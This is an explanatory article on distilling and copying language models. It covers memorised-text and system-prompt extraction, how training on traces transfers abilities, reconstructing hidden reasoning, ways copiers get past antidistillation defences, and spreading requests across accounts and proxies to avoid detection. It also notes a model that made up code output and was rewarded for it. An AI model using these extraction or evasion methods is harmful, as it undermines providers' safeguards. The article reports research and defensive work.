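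Reusing another developer's tokenizer can also save work. Meta took the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744 of its own. OpenAI had published the list, so Meta didn't have to infer it.

### Memorised text

A model can repeat some of its training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of such text from open models. ChatGPT rarely produced any in normal conversation, but when they made it abandon its chat style, it output training text at 150 times the usual rate. Researchers have since extracted entire copyrighted books, almost word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, in an experiment cited in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

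Memorised text is good evidence of what a model trained on, but it covers only part of the training data. It tends to be text that appears often in that data, such as famous books, which a rival can find more easily elsewhere. Copyright holders have more reason to care about it than competitors do.

One private document leaked in late 2025. Richard Weiss, a user of the forum LessWrong, noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was producing fragments of what looked like an internal document. He then recovered a long description of the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have, as The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reported. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it had trained Claude on the document. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), she said that the recovered versions contained some errors but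 that most were "pretty faithful".

This was a real part of Anthropic's training method, recovered from the model's answers alone. But it concerned Claude's character, so it would not have shown a rival how to make a model better at mathematics or programming. The secret also lasted only a few weeks. In January 2026, according to *Claude’s new constitution* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic released its full "constitution" for Claude, more than 35,000 tokens long, and effectively placed it in the public domain.

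### Hidden instructions

Most AI products begin every conversation with a system prompt, which tells the model what it is and how to behave. Users normally don't see it, but models often repeat it. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering system prompts from all 41 models it tested. The researchers checked whether repeated attempts produced the same text, and for OpenAI's o1 the average agreement was 0.89 out of 1. Agreement between attempts is weaker evidence than a comparison with the original prompt, because a model can invent the same answer twice.

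Coding products also give the model tool definitions, which list the actions it can request and the form each request must take. A customer can infer many of these definitions from the requests that reach their own machine, without any attack.

A rival could use a competitor's instructions almost immediately, and might save some trial and error in designing a product. But instructions written for one model may suit another less well, and they can only direct abilities that the rival's model already has. Some are already public. For example, Anthropic publishes the system prompt for Opus 4.5.

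### What developers publish and what they keep back

Developers who publish their models reveal far more about the design than outsiders have inferred about closed ones. Nikolić could look up the true sizes of 35 open-weight models to test the method for estimating size. Anyone who downloads such a model can read its number of layers, its hidden dimension and the rest of its architecture. For closed models, outsiders have had to rely on rough estimates and occasional exact measurements, such as the width of the last layer.

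Developers are more secretive about training data, even when they release the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often release a model without disclosing its data, and cite DeepSeek as an example. However, Meta's paper on the first LLaMA gave each source's share of the training data, and EleutherAI trained its GPT-NeoX model on a public collection called the Pile.

Outsiders also can't work out most of the training recipe, which includes how the developer filtered the data, which examples it used at each stage, how it designed the tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning, and which experiments failed. Even someone with all the weights of an open model can't simply read these choices from them. A customer of a closed model has at most whatever part of the last layer's weights the API still exposes.

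## How does training on another model's answers pass on its abilities?

A rival who can't discover how a model was trained can still use the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of another model, the student, to make those answers more probable. This can greatly raise the student's test scores, but the gain depends on what the answers contain and what the student could already do.

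### Learning from probabilities and from text

Distillation originally used more information than a commercial API now returns. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer the abilities of a large, slow network to a small one that needed less computation to run. They trained the small network to match all of the large one's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. For example, an image classifier shown a BMW might give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but "carrot" a far smaller one. Training on both probabilities also teaches the small network which things resemble each other.

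Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. If the teacher gives token i the probability p and the student gives it q, the loss for matching all the probabilities is

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i.$$

It is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An API customer usually sees only the token x that the teacher picked, so the loss becomes

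$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log q_x,$$

added up over all the tokens in the reply.

In the earlier three-token example, the teacher's probabilities were 67%, 24% and 9%. If the student starts with 50%, 30% and 20%, the full loss is about 0.90, and it would fall to 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly. With text alone, the loss is 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which token the teacher happened to generate.

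Training raises or lowers the student's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. If the teacher gives a token probability p and the student gives it q, training on the teacher's full probabilities pushes that token's logit by p − q. Training on the teacher's text pushes the logit by 1 − q for the token the teacher picked and by −q for every other token.

| What the student learns from | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
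|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | +0.17 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Text, if the teacher picked A | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Text, if the teacher picked B | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Text, if the teacher picked C | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.80 |

A single pick pushes the student too hard, and sometimes in the wrong direction. But the teacher picks A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%, and the average of the last three rows, weighted by those percentages, is exactly the first row. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that the same is true of whole replies, as long as the teacher draws them from its own unaltered probabilities. So a student that trains on text gets the right push on average, but with a lot of noise. The proof doesn't cover a customer who receives a summary instead of the teacher's reasoning, because a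 summary is not a sample of the teacher's own text.

Text is an especially slow way to learn about small probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has a one in a million chance of being a 3, according to the teacher, and a one in a billion chance of being a 7. Someone who saw only the teacher's picks would need about a million of them to notice the first possibility. Even with full probabilities, numbers this small barely affect the loss, so they divided the logits z by a "temperature" T before applying softmax:

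$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% become about 51%, 31% and 19%. The teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student returns to 1 afterwards.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested whether a small network could learn from a large one's answers, using images of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

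### Imitating ChatGPT

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT from its text looked more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's replies without using the API. They took about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They trained three base models on up to 150 million tokens of this text. The models were a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and two LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion.

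About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' replies with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Training them on more of ChatGPT's text didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

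The crowd workers had mostly been rating style. In one example, the best imitator explained how one machine learning algorithm improves on another. Its answer was laid out like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. A reader who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors.

Imitation worked much better when it was limited to a specific task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the factual recall test. Models trained on them improved sharply on the test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy.

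"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that a small amount of imitation data could not make up for a weak base model, because the base model had learned from about a thousand times as much text. It also acknowledged that a developer with a strong base model could use imitation to avoid paying people to write training examples. Much of the later work on distillation starts with a strong base model.

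### Worked solutions and bare answers

Chat replies also pass on less reasoning ability than worked solutions do. In one school problem, an aeroplane has 12 rows of eight seats, and passengers may use only three quarters of the seats. A student model that trains on the bare answer, that 24 seats stay empty, has to learn to reach it in a single step. A worked solution first multiplies 12 by 8 to get 96, then takes a quarter of 96. Each step is fairly easy to predict from the ones before it, and the same kinds of step appear in many other problems. Training on worked solutions also teaches the student to write out its own steps, so it does more computation before answering.

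Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *The Distillation Game*. They trained a student model, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion weights, on reasoning traces from three commercial models, none of them its maker's strongest. They then tested the student on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
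|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The rise from under 1% to over 50% makes the gain in ability look larger than it was. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, the same untrained model scored 0.8% on GSM8K in one set-up and 21.1% in another, so its very low scores were probably due largely to how the test presented the questions or read the answers. The comparison with bare answers is more useful. Traces raised the student's score from 3% to over 50% on GSM8K, but by only one to five percentage points on MATH. A small student can apparently learn the steps of school arithmetic this way, but not much competition mathematics.

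Allouah and colleagues also compared how much a student model learned from different amounts of a commercial model's work. It learned the most from full traces and generally the least from answers alone. Summaries, which are all that most providers now return, contained less information than full traces but still raised the student's scores considerably.

### A thousand examples or a million

Researchers had seen the value of traces in early 2025, soon after the first reasoning models began to display them. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace for each. They then picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They used these questions and traces to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

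The main test was the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The student model solved 8 problems before training and 15 after. It solved 17 when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The Gemini teacher solved 18. Training on all 59,000 traces took over 50 times as much computing and gave a score of 16, while training on 1,000 traces chosen at random gave 11. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

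Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer, so the student can't have improved mainly by learning correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data already contained a great deal of reasoning, and that the traces only activated an ability to reason that it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which uses the same model, states as fact that the result reveals reasoning ability "latent in pretrained weights".

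The student's size matters, as this explanation would predict. Javaheri and colleagues had another teacher answer the same 1,000 questions and trained two smaller Qwen models on the answers. The 7-billion-weight model improved from 70.0% to 79.6% across three mathematics tests. The 0.5-billion-weight model got 35.0% on GSM8K, slightly below the 35.6% it scored before this training. It may have had no hidden ability to activate, or the questions may have been too hard for it to learn from.

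Larger collections of traces produce stronger students. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. The version with 32 billion weights, also based on Qwen2.5, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself and 50% for the s1 student without the "Wait" trick. (DeepSeek was copying its own model here. How it trained R1 is a separate question.)

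In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out what makes a good set of training examples. In most of them, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 31,600 examples and changed one thing at a time. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples covering mathematics, programming and science. The model trained on this set beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 53%, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's model.

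The choice of questions mattered. One or two good sources of questions worked better than a mixture of 16, and it also helped to select harder questions or ones that drew long answers. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times was an easy way to enlarge the training set. Removing wrong answers did not help. In the mathematics experiments, students trained on answers checked by a GPT model averaged 40.0%, while students trained on a random selection of the same size averaged 41.6%. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many useful steps.

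A rival therefore doesn't need to know whether each stolen answer is correct, but it does need many good questions. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that such collections contain around a million prompts and that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part.

The 2025 results are largely consistent with those from 2023. Muennighoff et al. and Guha et al. started from much better base models and tested their students on the kinds of problems the students had trained on. Their work is closer to the narrow imitation that succeeded in 2023 than to the attempt to copy everything ChatGPT could do.

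### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

Most developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the student's own successful attempts. In its simplest form, the average change to the weights is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\, r(x)\, \nabla \log q(x) \,\right].$$

Here x is an attempt, q(x) is the student's probability of producing it, and r(x) is the reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in weights that would raise q(x) fastest. The average is over the student's own attempts. If the student often drops a minus sign, some of its attempts will contain that error and earn no reward, and the alternatives will become more likely.

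A teacher's solutions can't replace these attempts, because they don't contain the student's errors. If a developer puts them into the formula anyway, with a reward of 1 each, the result is just the text loss from earlier. That is imitation again. (Common RL algorithms do accept attempts from a slightly older version of the student.)

Training on the teacher's text can still prepare the student for RL. Suppose the student attempts each problem eight times. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of the eight will succeed less than 1% of the time, so there is almost never anything to reward. If imitation first raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 10, at least one will succeed 57% of the time.

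Researchers measure this potential with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability c on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-c)^k,$$

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@128 of 50%. One that solves every problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of only 5%, but its pass@128 is 99.9%. The second model gives RL much more to work with.

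As part of a study of defences against copying, Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation, RL, and distillation followed by RL. Both methods used the same questions, and the teacher was usually a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that had been trained with RL. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests. The researchers lacked the computing power to run RL after distillation on students with more than 3 billion weights.

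| Student | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not tested |

RL beat distillation for every student in the table, and distillation followed by RL did best wherever it was tested. The pass@k results suggest why the combination worked best. Distillation raised first-attempt accuracy less than RL did, but it did more to raise the chance of at least one success in many attempts. The later round of RL could then make those occasional successes reliable.

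Distillation and RL treat rare solutions differently. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, which the teacher uses equally often. A student that uses the first method 99.9% of the time has a full loss of 3.45, while one that uses both equally has a loss of 0.69. Distillation therefore strongly favours learning both methods. RL rewards the two students equally, since both always get the right answer, so it gives no incentive to keep the second method. However, a student trained to cover everything its teacher does may also give some probability to wrong answers that fall between the correct ones. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation for the pass@k results speculative.

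Distillation did beat RL in one case outside the table. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code for a problem and then made up the code's output. This often gave the right answer, so RL reinforced it. The teacher's solutions contained no code, and training on them stopped the model from doing this. Distillation raised the model's score to 84.7%, compared with 79.3% for RL.

RL is not always the stronger method. The distilled students saw only one answer to each question, and the weaker students trained on only about 8,000 questions. Guha and colleagues trained a model on 1.2 million examples without RL, and it beat the other models of its size with public training data, including those trained with RL. Among models with 32 billion weights, Javaheri and colleagues found that one RL-trained model scored 93.6%, one distilled from R1 scored 91.4%, and another RL-trained model,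 which had probably been trained on questions that were too easy, scored 85.1%. The quality and quantity of the data may matter more than the choice between the two methods. There is better evidence for using both, which a serious rival would presumably do.

### Abilities beyond the collected answers

A student can also pick up abilities that its training examples don't directly cover. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train their small network. It then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because it had learned that "3" was almost never the answer. After they corrected for this with a single adjustment, it misread only 14. The network had never seen a 3, but it had learned from the teacher's probabilities which images of other digits looked a little like one. A student trained only on the teacher's top answers would have received almost none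 of this information.

Training on a stronger model's answers in one subject can also improve a model's abilities in another. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a stronger model's answers in subjects related to the one they tested. This closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and the stronger one in the tested subject.

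Facts seem to transfer much less well. In the 2023 experiments, training on 100,000 of ChatGPT's general replies did not improve factual recall, probably because a model has to store facts rather than work them out. A rival who wants the teacher model's factual knowledge has to ask for it piece by piece or find it in ordinary text.

### The best teacher is not always the strongest model

Guha and colleagues compared three teachers and found that the best was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, even though R1 was stronger. R1 scored 8 points higher than QwQ on difficult science questions and 23 points higher on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. Students taught mathematics by QwQ averaged 44.2% across eight tests, compared with 41.6% for those taught by R1 and 30.6% for those taught by Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

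Some teachers make a student worse. Javaheri and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on solutions from several teachers. Its score rose from 70.0% to 80.1% with their usual teacher, and to 80.4% with one no larger than the student, but it fell to 54.4% with the newer Qwen3-14B. One possible reason is that the tests cut answers off after 2,048 tokens, so a student that copies a teacher's long solutions may run out of room before it reaches an answer.

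A student may also have trouble learning from a teacher that is much more capable. A strong model can skip steps that a weaker one needs, or rely on knowledge that the weaker one lacks. This fits the smaller teacher's slight advantage, but it doesn't explain why QwQ teaches so much better than Phi-4.

In Allouah and colleagues' work, commercial models used through an API were not clearly better teachers than a small open model. The teacher in their main experiments was DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion weights, which anyone can download. Its students reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, while the commercial models' students reached 52% to 55% on GSM8K and 12% to 16% on MATH. A stronger student might have learned more from the commercial models.

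Lambert reports the same pattern from larger projects. The teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, another open project, have found it very hard to switch to the strongest available teachers, and the best teacher has often been a smaller, unexpected model. So a company that collected answers from the best American model did not necessarily make its own model much better with them.

### From small students to frontier models

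Nearly all these experiments used students with half a billion to 32 billion weights, while some leading Chinese models have a trillion or more. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and rivals may care more about long programming tasks, where a model has to plan, act and recover from mistakes. Scores on GSM8K and the AIME are weak evidence of how well a model handles such tasks.

A larger student could gain more from a teacher, because it has more capacity to imitate a strong model and pretraining may have left it with more hidden ability to bring out. It could also gain less if it already reasons well, because it would have less to learn. In the table above, distillation before RL added 6 to 7 percentage points over RL alone for the Llama and Gemma students, but only about 1 point or less for the Qwen students. Qwen is a Chinese model family, so the smaller gain may better indicate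 what a Chinese developer could expect. The evidence is thin, though, since RL is known to affect Qwen models in unusual ways and the largest of these students had 3 billion weights.

Frontier training also involves much more work after the first round of imitation. Lambert says developers go on to generate and filter more data, then refine the model with extensive RL. He argues that distillation has become less important as RL has grown. This is an informed opinion, and developers don't publish the experiments that would settle it.

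He also points to a newer method, on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from teachers while producing its own text. The standard form requires the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. A developer can get these probabilities from its own models or from open-weight ones, but closed APIs generally don't return them.

Lambert thinks a leading model's answers help a developer most when it enters a subject in which it is far behind. He gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories have a large lead. A rival could collect suitable problems, get a frontier model to solve them, and start by training its own model on the solutions. The model would then have to improve further through its own attempts.

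## Can a provider prevent its model from being copied?

No published defence stops copying without making answers less useful to honest customers, but providers can make copying slower and more expensive. They can withhold part of the output, alter it so that a model trained on it learns less, or find and shut down the accounts that collect it.

### Hiding the reasoning

A student model learns much more from worked solutions than from bare answers, so reasoning traces are the obvious thing to withhold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return a summary of the reasoning at most. As a result, honest customers can't check how the model reached its answer. They do get a small benefit, since Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries reportedly keep models from leaking memorised passwords.

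Outsiders have bypassed the protections on hidden reasoning, and providers have since strengthened them. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three published methods for extracting hidden reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard interface, and none produced any.

A copier may not need the original reasoning, though. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to expand an answer and a short summary into a long worked solution, using traces from open models as examples. They collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries for 10,000 questions, at a cost of $173, and had the trained model write solutions to fit them. They then trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on these reconstructed solutions. The table gives the students' scores on competition mathematics (MATH500) and Indian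 engineering entrance problems (JEEBench). "Small R1" is a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
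| Reconstructions, learned from R1 | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
| Reconstructions, learned from small R1 | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Hiding the traces defeated a copier who trained directly on what the API returned. Training on the summaries and answers made both students much worse. This is surprising because Allouah and colleagues had found that summaries raised a student's scores considerably. The difference may be that their student was a base model that scored close to zero before training, while these two could already follow instructions and solve problems.

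The reconstructed solutions raised every score in the table, but the gains may be due more to R1 than to GPT-5.4 mini. The two models are about equally strong on these tests, and training the students on R1's own traces, which anyone can obtain without copying a closed model, worked about as well. When the small R1 was used for the reconstructions instead, Qwen gained only about three points on JEEBench and Llama's score hardly changed. Neither student improved on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with any of the reconstructions. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to help most when the closed model is much stronger than any open one. The experiment did not test that case, which is the one providers worry about most.

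A provider could withhold the summary as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this with R1 as the model to copy, so that they could compare the reconstructions with real traces. Training on real traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 43.7%. Training on reconstructions from summaries and answers raised it to 36.3%, and training on reconstructions from answers alone raised it to only 29.7%. Both kinds of reconstruction used the small R1, and most of the gain from them depended on the summary. When the researchers copied GPT-5.4 mini and used the full R1 for the reconstructions, removing the summary lowered Qwen's score by only about two points, perhaps because R1 was supplying much of the reasoning anyway.

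RECAST also works from answers alone. A second model receives the question and the final answer and writes a solution that connects them. Wang and colleagues produced such solutions for answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3, but they report a full run of their system on only one question and no results for any student. RECAST is therefore evidence that a model can write plausible reasoning to fit an answer, which few people would have doubted, but it doesn't show how much a student would learn from that reasoning.

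Javaheri and colleagues provide better evidence against summaries as a protection against copying, because they let the student continue with RL. They collected summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, had a weak open model fill in the missing steps, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the results. For Claude and GPT, they also had the full traces to compare. After RL, the students trained on the filled-in summaries did about as well on hard mathematics problems as those trained on the full traces.

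The benefit came from the summaries rather than the weak model's own ability. In a control experiment, the weak model wrote solutions without seeing any summaries, and training on those solutions gave no benefit after RL. But the student model was small, and the experiments covered only mathematics. When the researchers repeated the whole process with open models for a second round, the full traces gained a slight lead.

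### Answers that teach badly

A provider could also leave the text visible and spoil it as teaching material. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes the odds each time the model picks a token. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student and estimates how much each possible token would harm it. Harmful tokens then become more likely. In simplified form, the method changes each logit z to

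$$z_i' = z_i + \lambda d_i,$$

where d is the estimated harm and λ is a strength that the provider chooses.

In the earlier example with three tokens, the logits were 2, 1 and 0. If the second token has an estimated harm of 1, the others have none, and λ is 1, the second token's probability rises from 24% to 47%, the same as the first token's. Honest customers also get the second token about twice as often, so the method makes the provider's own model worse.

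Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They think even the smallest of these losses would probably be too large for a commercial provider to accept. The table gives the students' average scores on three mathematics tests, first after distillation and then after further RL.

| Teacher's text | Qwen 0.5B, distilled | Qwen 0.5B, then RL | Llama 3B, distilled | Llama 3B, then RL |
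|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no distillation) | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low alteration | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild alteration | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High alteration | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

Low and mild alteration no longer made a difference to the Qwen student after RL. But distillation had little benefit for the defence to remove. RL without distillation reached 40.3%, and unaltered text added only 0.3 points. Minerva, one of the three tests, is more informative because distillation did help there. Unaltered text raised the score after RL from 36.9% to 39.4%, and mildly altered text raised it to 39.2%.

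The Llama student is the better test because it benefited more from distillation, and its results were the opposite. Copying unaltered text raised its score 3.6 points above what RL achieved alone, while copying altered text left it two to three points below. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered teacher may simply have been a worse teacher. The provider would still have succeeded in that case, if its customers would accept the worse model. So this defence sometimes still works after RL, despite the title of their paper, "Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning".

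Whether a defence works also depends on the attacker. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) criticise most researchers for assuming a copier who makes little effort, asking each question once and training on whatever comes back. They say every claim about a defence should specify how many requests the copier can make (Q), how many different questions the copier has (D), and what the API lets a customer do and see (P).

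Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling to show how much a copier's countermeasures matter. In its original evaluation, the method cut the student model's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher model's own accuracy fell by 20%. The retest used the same models and the same 5,231 grade-school problems. The altered text often repeated itself, and deleting the repetitions raised the student's accuracy significantly. The copier could also retry questions that the teacher had got wrong. With twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings tested.

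Honest customers would have to retry too. If the altered model were right 70% of the time on every question, a customer would need an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts to get a correct answer. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test should allow the copier at least as many attempts as the defence forces on honest customers. Under that test, the stronger settings also failed, because damaging the answers more makes customers retry more, so the copier gets more attempts too.

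Some providers let customers write the start of the model's reply, and fixing just the first word raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points. Anthropic removed this feature from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A defence that works on one company's API may therefore fail on another's.

A provider can also let the model reason normally and rewrite the trace before anyone sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to rewrite the traces, with instructions to keep the answer correct but make the text bad for training. An automatic search improved the instructions by testing them on stand-in student models. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both school and competition mathematics, and their accuracy was up to 61% lower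 than when trained on the originals.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the school problems and 22% on the competition ones, because the model that rewrote its answers corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion weights, while the teacher had 7 billion. A company protecting its best model couldn't expect the same gain, because it has no better model to correct it. Running a second model on every reply also takes time and money.

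Ma and colleagues tested whether a copier could get around the defense by paraphrasing the traces. Paraphrasing with a small program made the traces even worse for training. They didn't try a strong language model as the paraphraser. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the effect would hold under RL.

A strong paraphraser did defeat a similar defence. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) spare honest customers by altering replies only for users whom the provider suspects of copying. They change the teacher's writing style by adjusting the numbers inside the model as it writes:

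$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert \hat{v}.$$

Here x is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, ‖x‖ is its length as a vector, and α sets the strength. The direction v̂ comes from comparing the model's internal numbers when it writes normally with those when it writes in the chosen style. In the first of the four styles, the model turns to an irrelevant problem before coming back, and in the second it starts with a wrong approach and then corrects itself. The third style is full of jargon, and the fourth reads like the rough notes of someone working through a problem.

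Mixing the four styles reduced students' accuracy on mathematics by roughly 6% to 12%. This modest effect disappeared when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a freely available model, rewrote the replies in plain prose. Students even learned more from some of the rewritten replies than from the teacher's normal ones. Ngo and Chattopadhyay suggest that the long detours contained extra information, which the rewriting model kept.

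Their method also needs a reliable way to spot copiers. When they altered only half of the training replies, as if the provider had missed half of a copier's traffic, students did about as well as with no defence. Students did much worse only when at least three quarters of the replies were altered. They left the opposite mistake, treating an honest customer as a copier, for future work. Such a customer would get odd, rambling answers and no explanation.

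Little of this seems to have reached commercial products. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to that analysis, Anthropic's API silently added fake tool definitions to some sessions, presumably to contaminate any training data collected from them. The same leak showed that Anthropic summarised the model's reasoning between actions.

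### Finding the copiers

A provider can rarely tell from a single request whether the sender is trying to copy its model, because a mathematician who wants a proof and a rival who wants proofs as training data may type the same words. The provider has a better chance if it looks at many requests together, since an ordinary customer has little reason to send thousands of unrelated exam problems.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company tries to prevent copying. Anthropic looks for irregular activity in account data and tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts, so that it can act against all of them at once. It has also trained classifiers to detect extraction attempts. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a copying campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Accounts that appear to resell access or operate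 from an unsupported country may have to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans those that fail.

These measures have caught copiers but have not always stopped them. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Javaheri and colleagues concluded from public reports that this kind of detection probably works only in hindsight. Anthropic suggests that it now blocks some requests as they arrive, but doesn't say how much a copier typically collects first. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic can't count the campaigns it has missed.

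A copier could spread its requests over enough accounts that none sends an unusual number. Guha and colleagues' largest training set had 1.2 million examples. A thousand accounts could collect that many in 12 days if each sent 100 requests a day, which would be normal for a programmer using a coding tool. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.2 million replies would cost about $21,000, though a stronger model would cost more.

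Stricter detection flags more honest customers. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 10,000 accounts belong to copiers, and that its detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. It would flag 90 copiers and 99 honest customers. The provider can ask all 189 for identification, which is a nuisance for the honest ones but probably better than banning them or secretly giving them worse answers. However, a proxy service can pass identity checks with somebody else's documents or use a real company's stolen access key.

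Some collected data never passes through the copier's own accounts. According to Anthropic, proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to developers. Most of those customers may be asking ordinary questions, so their requests would not look like an attempt to copy the model. A provider has to find the proxy service, and identity checks are more useful for that than analyzing the questions.

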